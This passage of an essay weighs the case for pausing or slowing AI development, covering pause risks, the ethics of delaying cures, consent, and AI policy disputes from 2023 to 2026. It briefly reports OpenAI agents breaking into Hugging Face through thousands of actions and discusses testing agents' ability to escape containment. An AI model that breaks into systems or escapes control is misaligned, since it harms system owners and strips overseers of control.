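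The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a careful developer could limit this danger. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to Alexander, he describes a company that stops training more capable models and has its staff work on alignment and products, then resumes training if its rivals don't follow. The company would lose part of its lead if its rivals didn't join, but it would have done some safety research. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

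Bostrom compares pauses according to who imposes them:

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer alone | A rival catches up | It is too short, because leads last only months |
| One government's companies | A political decision | Work moves abroad, or into military projects that the rule exempts |
| All countries, by treaty | A new agreement | Some countries cheat, or strict enforcement makes the ban permanent |

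Moving AI work into the military could be especially harmful because it might lead to more destructive uses, less openness and weaker alignment research. Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

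Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. Besides those already mentioned, they include a recession that makes countries more hostile to one another, a powerful enforcement agency that pushes society towards totalitarianism, and useless paperwork that crowds out real safety work. A pause would also prolong exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

Several items on the list concern the campaign for a pause rather than the pause itself. Campaigners might become violent, provoke AI companies into playing down the risks, or lose credibility if nobody listens and no disaster follows. Bostrom thinks these dangers are plausible but gives no probabilities. They are reasons for care in campaigning, but they don't count against a rule already in force. There is also some evidence against the fear of lost credibility. No general pause followed the open letter of March 2023, yet the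 heads of the largest laboratories were calling for a slowdown three and a half years later. Bostrom adds that even an unsuccessful campaign could have good effects, such as more money for safety research.

Hardware may also accumulate during a pause. If chips gave twice as much computing power for the same price every two years, a developer who resumed after ten years could buy 32 times as much for the same money. Unused improvements in algorithms would add to this gain. AI might then advance in one large jump, which would give people less time to notice problems than steady progress would. Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI, if the company did apply two years of stored-up research to pretraining at once in 2026.

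A treaty could prevent such a jump by limiting how fast developers may scale up after a pause. The pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, so manufacturers would build fewer of them and have less reason to improve them. That would make a sudden jump less likely, but it raises the opposite worry that development might never properly restart.

### Whether a pause would end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of low investment. On this account, rapidly growing investment drives most recent progress and depends on momentum. Once investors lost confidence, AI would advance only as fast as chips improved. The post concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

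Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, written in November, Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. A badly designed rule would usually slow AI development unintentionally, which she considers a minor loss compared with the dangers of regulating too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time. She compares fearing that it would to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, she argues, later generations will remember that they could build it.

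For people alive today, the first part of her argument depends on how much risk a rule removes. At the highest estimate for AI medicine, a year's delay would lead to 68 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 120 times as many people, so the worst result of regulating too little is far worse than a year's unnecessary delay. But a rule that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, far fewer than the number who might die because of the delay. The loss from over-regulation is minor only if the rule removes much more risk than that, if AI would prevent far fewer deaths, or if future generations count.

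Some past halts ended within a few years, while others lasted for decades. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a voluntary stop to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they replaced it with safety rules the following year. The American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017. But the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. During the two scientific halts, people were working on the rules that would replace them, which suggests that a pause on AI is more likely to end if someone is responsible for setting the conditions for ending it.

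A pause could also become permanent because people keep extending it. Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Those who control the launch may be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and so may their successors. Officials who fear blame for approvals more than for delays would make repeated postponement more likely. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single country or international body were in control. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an earlier interview in which he said that never building such AI would be tragic, and that this was a real but unlikely possibility.

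Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters a great deal to someone who expects superintelligence to extend life to 1,400 years. If launching carries a 20 percent risk of death, people can expect an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. A pause that lowers the risk to 15 percent raises this to 1,190, but if the pause never ends, people get only about 40. The pause therefore raises life expectancy only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 70 ÷ 1,150, or about 6 percent. Counting deaths during the pause would lower this limit further. For someone who expects superintelligence to extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit is 27 percent before counting those deaths.

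Even a temporary halt would be permanent for the people in the invisible graveyard, who would die before it ended. If it lasted 30 years, about a quarter of the people alive today would die in that time. Grace's argument gives good reason to expect that humanity would get a second chance, but many people who are now old or ill would not live to see it.

### How fast safety research advances

Nobody has measured ΔP, the change in extinction risk, for any rule. Researchers can observe only whether extinction happens, and they can't compare a world that delayed AI with an otherwise identical one that went ahead. Instead, they have to estimate how fast safety research reduces the risk.

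McAleese gives one of the few explicit figures, guessing that each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. He reasoned that research would slow as people solved the easier problems, but that more researchers would join and their work would become more relevant as AI came to resemble the systems that matter. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. He also estimated that solving alignment would take about 50 years, but this is the same guess in another form, since he started from a risk of 50 percent.

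McAleese thought an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten was enough for comparing AI with other existential risks, which vary in size by much more than that. That margin is too wide for deciding whether a delay is worth the deaths it causes. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the reduction is just above the highest break-even figure of 0.83 points. A reduction of a tenth of a point a year is well below that figure, though it would still be enough to justify delay if AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths.

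His guess also dates from 2022, before AI could do much research itself. Bostrom expects that developers could use the dangerous system's abilities to speed up safety work, which is one of his reasons for pausing late. If Bostrom is right, a ban on stronger models might slow the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way nebulous. Even taking those plans into account, he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. One difficulty is that researchers have no accepted measure of the danger that a superintelligence would escape control, so they have to choose a research direction without one.

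Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones is widening. If AI stays much better at checkable tasks, AI agents may quickly solve the safety problems that people can already measure while humans still have to work out which other problems matter. In that case, calendar time would remain valuable even with millions of AI agents doing research.

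A delay also removes little risk if hardly anyone uses the time for safety research, and without a delay even excellent research may come too late. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether money and effort should go to alignment or to slowing AI, and each persuaded the other on many points.

Developers could make ΔP less of a guess by measuring how a fixed delay changes test results. For example, they might run the same agents through the same escape tests before and after a three-month pause. If successful escapes fell from 20 to 5 per 1,000 attempts, the pause would have improved containment by a known amount. Converting that improvement into a lower probability of extinction would still require an estimate, which nobody has, of how often such an escape would lead to catastrophe.

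## Whether preventing a cure is a way of killing

Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a simple count of deaths doesn't distinguish between the two. Some opponents of AI rules argue that delaying AI counts as killing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples included deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

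The charge of murder combines three moral claims:

- A death that results from delay is as bad as any other death.
- People who delay a cure do harm and don't merely fail to help.
- They are to blame for the deaths, as murderers are.

It is easy to accept that dying of cancer because a cure came late is as bad as dying from a faulty drug, since the person loses as much either way. In an online exchange about Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, one participant said that if others stopped a cure from being developed in time to save him, he wouldn't care that they called it a "foregone benefit", because "I still died". His opponent conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but blamed the disease. Counting lives lost and saved requires agreement only about the harm, so someone who rejects the word "murder" can still count every death.

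### Removing a lifeline

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that it takes stronger reasons to justify doing harm than allowing it, though an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. On Quinn's view, a regulator whose delay does harm needs a larger benefit to justify the delay than one who merely fails to help.

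A regulator who blocks a drug intervenes between a patient who wants to buy it and a company that wants to sell it, whereas Jones only stood by. The closest cases in the literature involve someone removing a protection. In one, by Jeff McMahan, a person jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the person's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the person, despite never touching them. In another, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village. He phones to cancel the gift, and seems only to let the villagers die.

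McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the help, since the man withdraws his own money while the enemy removes someone else's net. Matthew Hanser puts both cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is usually no worse than letting die, but is worse when the person who removes the help doesn't own it. An official who blocks a finished drug doesn't own the drug, so on either view the official looks more like the enemy than the man who withdraws his money. This supports the libertarian case against drug regulation.

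Samuel Rickless defends the opposite view, that removing a protection merely allows harm. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless would say the passer-by let the first person die. An official who delays a drug to protect other patients has a similar motive.

Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers two kinds of slowdown that also differ in whose work is stopped. When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, it withheld its own work, much as the man withheld his own money. A government that forbids a company to train a model blocks someone else's work.

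### A cure that nobody has made

Restricting frontier AI usually doesn't take a cure away from patients, because the cure doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Timothy Hall argues that how wrong it is to deny someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. A patient who has paid for a drug has a strong claim to it, but nobody has a comparable claim to a drug that a future model might help discover. A developer does own its computers, so a ban may wrong it without wronging the patients.

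In the online exchange, the critic of the murder charge drew a similar distinction. He pointed out that cancer patients can sue a factory whose chemicals made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an agency that refused a grant. His opponent answered that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and that a government which forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine does the same. The critic replied that a surgeon who stops in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, so force isn't what matters. He added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the people the research might have saved still can't sue.

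Lawsuits are a poor test of morality, because a court needs a known victim and proof of what caused the harm, which the invisible graveyard lacks. But the two examples still differ in an important way, because the surgeon has accepted responsibility for a particular patient and the rescue is already under way, while the scientist has no patients and may be years of uncertain work away from a cure. The critic's one exception, for research that the public has already paid for, could cover a good deal of medical science but much less of frontier AI, which private investors mostly fund.

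Calling every blocked benefit a harm also has odd results. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on these puzzles, warns in passing about commenting on grant applications that would otherwise have succeeded. If stopping such a grant counted as doing harm, an honest reviewer who advised against a weak cancer project would need the kind of justification required for injuring someone.

The case for calling delay a harm is therefore strongest when a tested product is ready and someone wants to buy it. Keeping a proven driverless car off the road would come close to removing the net, while delaying a general model that might help a laboratory find a drug ten years later is more like making the scientist retire.

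### Blame

Even someone who causes a death is not necessarily a murderer. The encyclopedia gives the example of a driver who hits and kills one person while trying to avoid killing more people, but doesn't intend the death. Fortune (2023) asked in response to Andreessen whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. A general pause would slow medical research too, but its supporters regard that as a side effect, so they resemble the driver more than a murderer.

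The driver would still be to blame if there had been no larger group, or if a glance at the road would have shown another way out. Officials are also to blame if they exaggerate the danger of AI or never ask how many people their rule will kill. Whether they deserve blame depends on the evidence they had about the benefits and harms of delay, so calling them murderers at the outset doesn't settle the question.

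If preventing a cure counts as killing, then allowing deaths through a lack of oversight should count too. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a critical commentary, points out that Andreessen makes only the first charge. If an untested model helped someone spread a virus, its developer would have a more direct part in those deaths than a regulator has in deaths from a late cure.

### Who agreed to the risk

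Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that AI developers, unlike the driver, have hardly asked any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He compares them to the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 without completely ruling out that it would ignite the atmosphere.

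Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström doubts that the same rule could work for a whole society, because a single objector could stop any large project. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

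Quinn's work on killing gives a reason to ask for people's consent before putting them at risk. Quinn argued that if others could rightly kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. A developer who justifies a risk only by a rise in average life expectancy treats people much as if their bodies belonged to the community. But almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that any action may lead to unforeseeable deaths in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm could leave people unable to act. So consent can be necessary only above some level of risk.

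There is no agreement on what risk of extinction is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance from continued AI development. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk from a single model amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he hesitates to rely on this calculation for such a small probability. He also warns against applying Aaronson's figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2 percent each, extinction would be more likely than survival.

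Opponents of drug regulation answer that the dying never consented to delay, and this answer also applies to AI. Cato Unbound's *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017) quotes the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, who observes that people may agree to take dangerous drugs but can't agree to policies under which they die waiting for better ones. She thinks patients should have far more control over the risks they take, as Anomaly explains in a review of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. In Cato Unbound she notes that the law already lets people climb cliffs without ropes and work as commercial fishermen.

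Those activities, like taking an unproven drug, mostly endanger the people who choose them, whereas launching superintelligence could endanger everyone. Still, Flanigan's point about consent exposes a weakness in Häggström's proposal, which requires a majority to go ahead but not to wait. Suppose 45 percent of people wanted to launch superintelligence, 35 percent wanted to wait and the rest were undecided. The world would wait, even though more people wanted to launch. The best defence of this imbalance is that people can vote again after a delay but not after extinction, although this would not help those who died during the delay.

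Jan Kulveit criticised Bostrom for leaving out much of what people value. He also thought the surgery analogy replaced the patient's own choice with that of a "utilitarian social planner". Bostrom answered that analysing an operation can help a patient decide whether to have it, and that his paper leaves open who should decide about AI. He expects that the actual decision will not be fully legitimate, whatever anyone recommends.

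### The old and the young

Collective consent is difficult partly because a delay affects people differently. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and people care only about living long enough to receive its cures. Someone in their late eighties with a 10 percent chance of dying within a year should accept a one-year delay only if it lowers the risk to about 11 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying that year is about 0.07 percent, lowering the risk to 19.94 percent would be enough. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so a vote based on self-interest would probably favour waiting.

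Bostrom adds that poor people also have reason to want speed. Their present lives are harder, so they have less to lose and more to gain. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in remaining years, but he thinks they don't close it. His argument assumes that new medicines would reach the poor, which often has not happened in the past.

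He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A hundred dollars usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. But even if a rich person without cash needed the money just as much for a taxi home, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person. Since the old, sick and poor gain most from speed, giving them priority generally favours an earlier launch. For the old, though, the result depends on what makes someone badly off:

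| Measure of being worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years left to live | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Few years lived so far | The young | Later |
| A short life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 more than the young, who can expect decades of medical progress | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Not yet having had about seventy years | The young | Much later |

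Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks the younger person has no stronger claim to it. But both would have equally short lives without the dose, so we can't use the example to decide between a delay that would kill an 85-year-old and a launch that might kill a child.

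The view Bostrom calls the "full cup" holds that about seventy years is a full life, so an early death is a misfortune but life much beyond seventy adds little. On this view, an early launch endangers the young, who have not had their seventy years, to offer the old something they hardly need.

Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable now because old age often brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

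This is good evidence that life after seventy has value, and it seriously weakens the full-cup view. But it doesn't show that an old person's claim to more life is as strong as a child's. Someone can agree that an 85-year-old would enjoy another century and still think it unfair to risk a child's first seventy years for it. The patients in the study were also trading away their own time, not endangering other people.

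### Victims whom nobody can name

People's judgments about such choices also depend on wording. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1981, volunteers chose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said that one plan would certainly save 200 people and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain plan. When they said instead that the certain plan would result in 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

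The phrase "invisible graveyard" has a similar effect, because it describes lives that medicine might have saved as deaths. In another online discussion, an advocate of faster AI thought that public support for caution would depend on whether a poll mentioned extinction or the elderly relatives whom AI might save. A majority for either caution or faster AI might therefore reflect the poll's wording as much as people's considered values.

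The philosopher Frances Kamm doubts that framing explains the whole distinction between doing and allowing harm. Suppose a driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes arrive, and can get there in time only by running over someone in the road. Death would be a loss for all six people, yet it still seems wrong to kill one to save five.

Sympathy also depends on whether people can identify the victim. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people would send a flood of donations to a sick girl who needed an operation, but few would cry over a tax cut that let hospitals decline and slightly raised the number of deaths. Economists call the girl an identified victim and those who die because of the tax cut statistical victims, because no one can tell which deaths it caused. Later experiments have found mixed evidence that people give more to identified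 victims.

Proponents of the invisible graveyard argument use this contrast to explain why regulators fear approving a bad product more than delaying a good one. With superintelligence, however, the victims on both sides are statistical. Nobody can name the patients who will die because a cure arrives late, or the people whom a cautious rule will save. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to identify the dead. Identifiable victims are more likely to come from smaller accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Sympathy for these victims could make rules too strict for products that save lives on balance, while leaving rules too lax for systems that could kill everyone.

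## How the argument has been used in AI policy disputes since 2023

### The pause letter and "The costs of caution"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading laboratories paused. The letter said AI would bring a flourishing future if developers took their time, but it did not discuss who might die during the pause.

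Critics of a moratorium on AI soon pointed to the deaths it could cause. Josh Cason, a Twitter user, argued that if AI could greatly speed up medical research, people with terminal illnesses who might not live until Christmas had no time to wait.

The journalist Kelsey Piper took this objection seriously in "The costs of caution", an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She granted that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could, in some sense, prevent nearly all of those deaths. With AI that could do research, the world might have hundreds of millions of first-rate biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands. A cure for cancer once expected in 2200 would then have a good chance of arriving within years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She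 still wanted AI development to go slower, because she thought humanity could not recover from the worst kind of mistake.

About 150,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 27 million over the six months of the proposed pause. Piper did not blame those deaths on the pause, and she would have been wrong to do so, because the models that the letter would have delayed in 2023 were far from being able to cure most diseases.

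Some of her readers doubted the medical forecast. One pointed out that scientists had designed a Covid-19 vaccine very quickly but then needed much longer to test, make and distribute it. Another replied that such a lag hardly mattered, because if the AI arrived in 2035 and the cure in 2040, the cure would still come 160 years early. A third had thought about the question while their wife was dying, and favoured caution even though people like her would not live to benefit.

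In the *New York Times* that March, safety advocates Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to a plane that half of its engineers had given a 10 percent chance of crashing. One of Piper's readers objected that this leaves out the destination. Almost everyone would refuse such a flight to an ordinary country, but some might accept it to reach a place without disease or poverty. Another reader replied that everyone has to board in the case of AI.

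### Andreessen's essays

Marc Andreessen published his two essays while Congress was deciding what to do about AI. "Why AI Will Save the World" appeared in June 2023, and its promises included an endlessly helpful AI tutor for every child. His manifesto followed on 16 October. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him and would host him as a star guest at his AI forum on 24 October.

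Andreessen gave no number of deaths to support his charge of murder, and no estimate of how long any rule would delay AI. Instead he listed enemies, which according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* included "existential risk", the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the usual term for policing abuse on internet platforms. The list grouped people who fear extinction with people who worry about biased software, though the two groups often disagree. Axios pointed out that many academic critics of AI dismissed both the fear of extinction and investors' optimism as hype.

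404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since most of his opponents like technology and want a say in how companies use it. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told the site that they too had objected to particular uses of machines, not to machines themselves. Both outlets added that investors like Andreessen stood to gain most from AI. His financial interest is a good reason to ask for the figures he left out, though it doesn't make the claim false.

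Six days after Schumer's forum, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Disputes over legislation, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz, mostly argued that the bill would drive companies out of the state and discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. Supporters answered that it covered only the most expensive models and the gravest harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it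 that September, chiefly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The argument that regulation causes deaths by delaying cures was at most a minor theme in the dispute.

Brian Williamson used the argument against the EU's AI Act in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He noted that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that Google DeepMind hoped to cut drug discovery from five years to two. To show that "delay can be deadly", he cited a study of breast cancer surgery in which an eight-week delay raised the risk of death by 17 percent and a twelve-week delay by 26 percent.

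Those percentages describe patients who already have a diagnosis and are waiting for an operation that works, not the effect of a law. Williamson argued that AI could shorten the wait by making care cheaper, but he did not estimate how much longer anyone would wait because of the AI Act. He also accepted that new drugs would still have to pass clinical trials, and that a driverless car might begin with a licence restricting where and when it could drive. But he opposed a second set of rules for products that already had to meet safety standards.

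The next American dispute was over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Supporters of federal limits on state laws argued that companies would face fifty conflicting sets of rules and that the United States might lose its lead over China. Their opponents replied that Congress would remove the states' protections without replacing them with federal ones.

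Some people who funded the side favoring federal limits also used the graveyard argument. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. He has claimed that the FDA has killed millions of people. Gieringer's estimate of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade would total about 130,000 to 760,000 since 1962, even if the agency had never become faster. To reach millions, one would have to add a large number for drugs that companies never developed, and nobody knows how many lives those would have saved.

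### A patient's case for going slower

By 2026 a cure for cancer had become the standard example of what people would lose if AI development slowed down. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, described one of the most common arguments that AI executives make, which is that if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die". The guest, Emilia Javorsky, the physician who supports approval rules for AI, disputed the premise and argued that companies were using a false promise to justify a dangerous race.

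Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, wrote about the same promise in June, in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She hoped that GPT-6 would be a disappointment, even though she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with her mutation has had breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother was diagnosed at 45, and Pierson, at 35, had just had her ovaries removed. She had known Dario Amodei for fifteen years. He had been her mentor when both of them wanted to use AI to detect cancer, and he now predicts that AI could reduce deaths from the disease by 95 percent.

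Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a 95 percent reduction would prevent about 9.5 million deaths a year. A one-year delay that postponed all of that benefit would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to break even for people alive today.

Pierson doubts that AI is so close to curing cancer. AI has improved fastest in chess, mathematics and programming, where it can practise without limit and see at once whether it has succeeded. Data on cancer are finite because they come from slow experiments and trials, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. Most AI experts in a survey she advised on expected slower progress than the heads of AI laboratories do. She also thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI they have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English.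 She would welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, but she wants delay because the same systems will affect everything else and institutions are not ready.

Pierson's example was Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. Pierson observed that this made Fable 5 much less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. A critic of precaution could use the same case to argue that safety measures hold up medical research. However, the loss to researchers was probably small if they could still use the older models.

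Pierson supports a delay even though she is one of the people the argument's supporters say it would kill. Her doubts about a quick cure make that choice easier. If she expected AI to prevent breast cancer within five years, supporting a delay would mean accepting a much greater danger to herself. Another woman with the same mutation who trusted Amodei's forecast could reasonably oppose a delay, and Pierson can't give up a cure on her behalf.

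### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Late in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wanted to slow down alone.

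The signatories of the joint statement asked the American government to help countries develop the technical methods and rules they would need to control the pace of automated AI development. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described this as a call to slow AI down. Some signatories did want that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that going slower would give people much-needed time. But the signatories jointly requested only the means of slowing down. Developing those means would not delay any cure, so the lost-lives argument applies to a later decision to use them.

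OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, and Hugging Face had to reconstruct 17,600 actions that the agents took over two and a half days. The AI Daily Brief newsletter's survey of the reactions, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), describes the attack as almost certainly the main reason for the letter.

The newsletter also collected objections, none of which concerned patients. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for begging the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. Samira Khan accused them of signalling moral superiority. The entrepreneur Suhail Doshi preferred to regulate only laboratories that ship unsafe models. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thought it outrageous for the two leading laboratories to seek limits on everyone else, and predicted that a global authority would weaken America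 without restraining China. Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and Xiaoyin Qu made a similar point about Kimi, a Chinese model.

Supporters answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying the labs could not solve the problem alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, compared the request to preparing for a storm that a forecaster thinks has an even chance of arriving. The comparison is a good reply to people who thought the statement premature, but it does not settle whether China would take part. The statement never mentions China by name.

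### Cancer as an argument for AI

On 16 August, Amodei wrote on X that saying AI would cure cancer had become more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people thought it deceptive. Two announcements followed within three days, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine. Anthropic announced that Claude had used specialised models and research tools to design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. Then Moderna and Merck reported that a personalised cancer vaccine, designed with the help of machine learning, had met its main goal in a phase 3 trial against melanoma.

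Both results made the promise more concrete, but the proteins were still at the laboratory stage, years away from any patient. The vaccine was already in its final trial, so a pause on new frontier models that summer would not have delayed it. DeepTech also warns against reading too much into official totals. The FDA has received more than 500 applications for medicines that involved AI since 2016, but the AI may only have helped to choose a dose or check production quality. Of the 950 AI medical devices the agency had authorised by the time of a 2025 study, 723 were for radiology.

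In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says she thinks a cancer cure would not win the public over to AI. She noticed that people who fear AI and people who want it faster had both settled on cancer as their best argument for the technology. This was after a poll suggested that Americans had become more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Teslo believes that people fear losing their purpose and control over their lives, which a promise of better health does not address. She calls curing disease a noble mission but would not accept it in return for making most people permanently unnecessary.

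Her argument concerns what makes a life worth living, so even an exact count of the deaths from delay would not refute it. But it mainly reflects the concerns of people who expect to be healthy, and a patient with months to live may care less about what work will mean in twenty years.

### Amodei's September essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

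Amodei began by repeating his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He recalled his father's death and added that he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Not building AI, he wrote, "deprives humanity of benefits". He still wanted to slow how fast models improve, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave.

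His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
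3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei did not say how many people might die because of the slower pace, but his forecasts allow a rough estimate. By the earlier calculation based on his "compressed century", a one-year delay would lead to 30 to 40 million deaths if treatments reached patients a full year later. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.37 to 0.49 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If much of that risk is extinction, the reduction would easily be large enough. The number of deaths should also be lower than the estimate, because he proposes to slow the improvement of models, not to halt their training or use.

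Musk and Altman agreed within a day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports that Altman promised to accept similar outside oversight.

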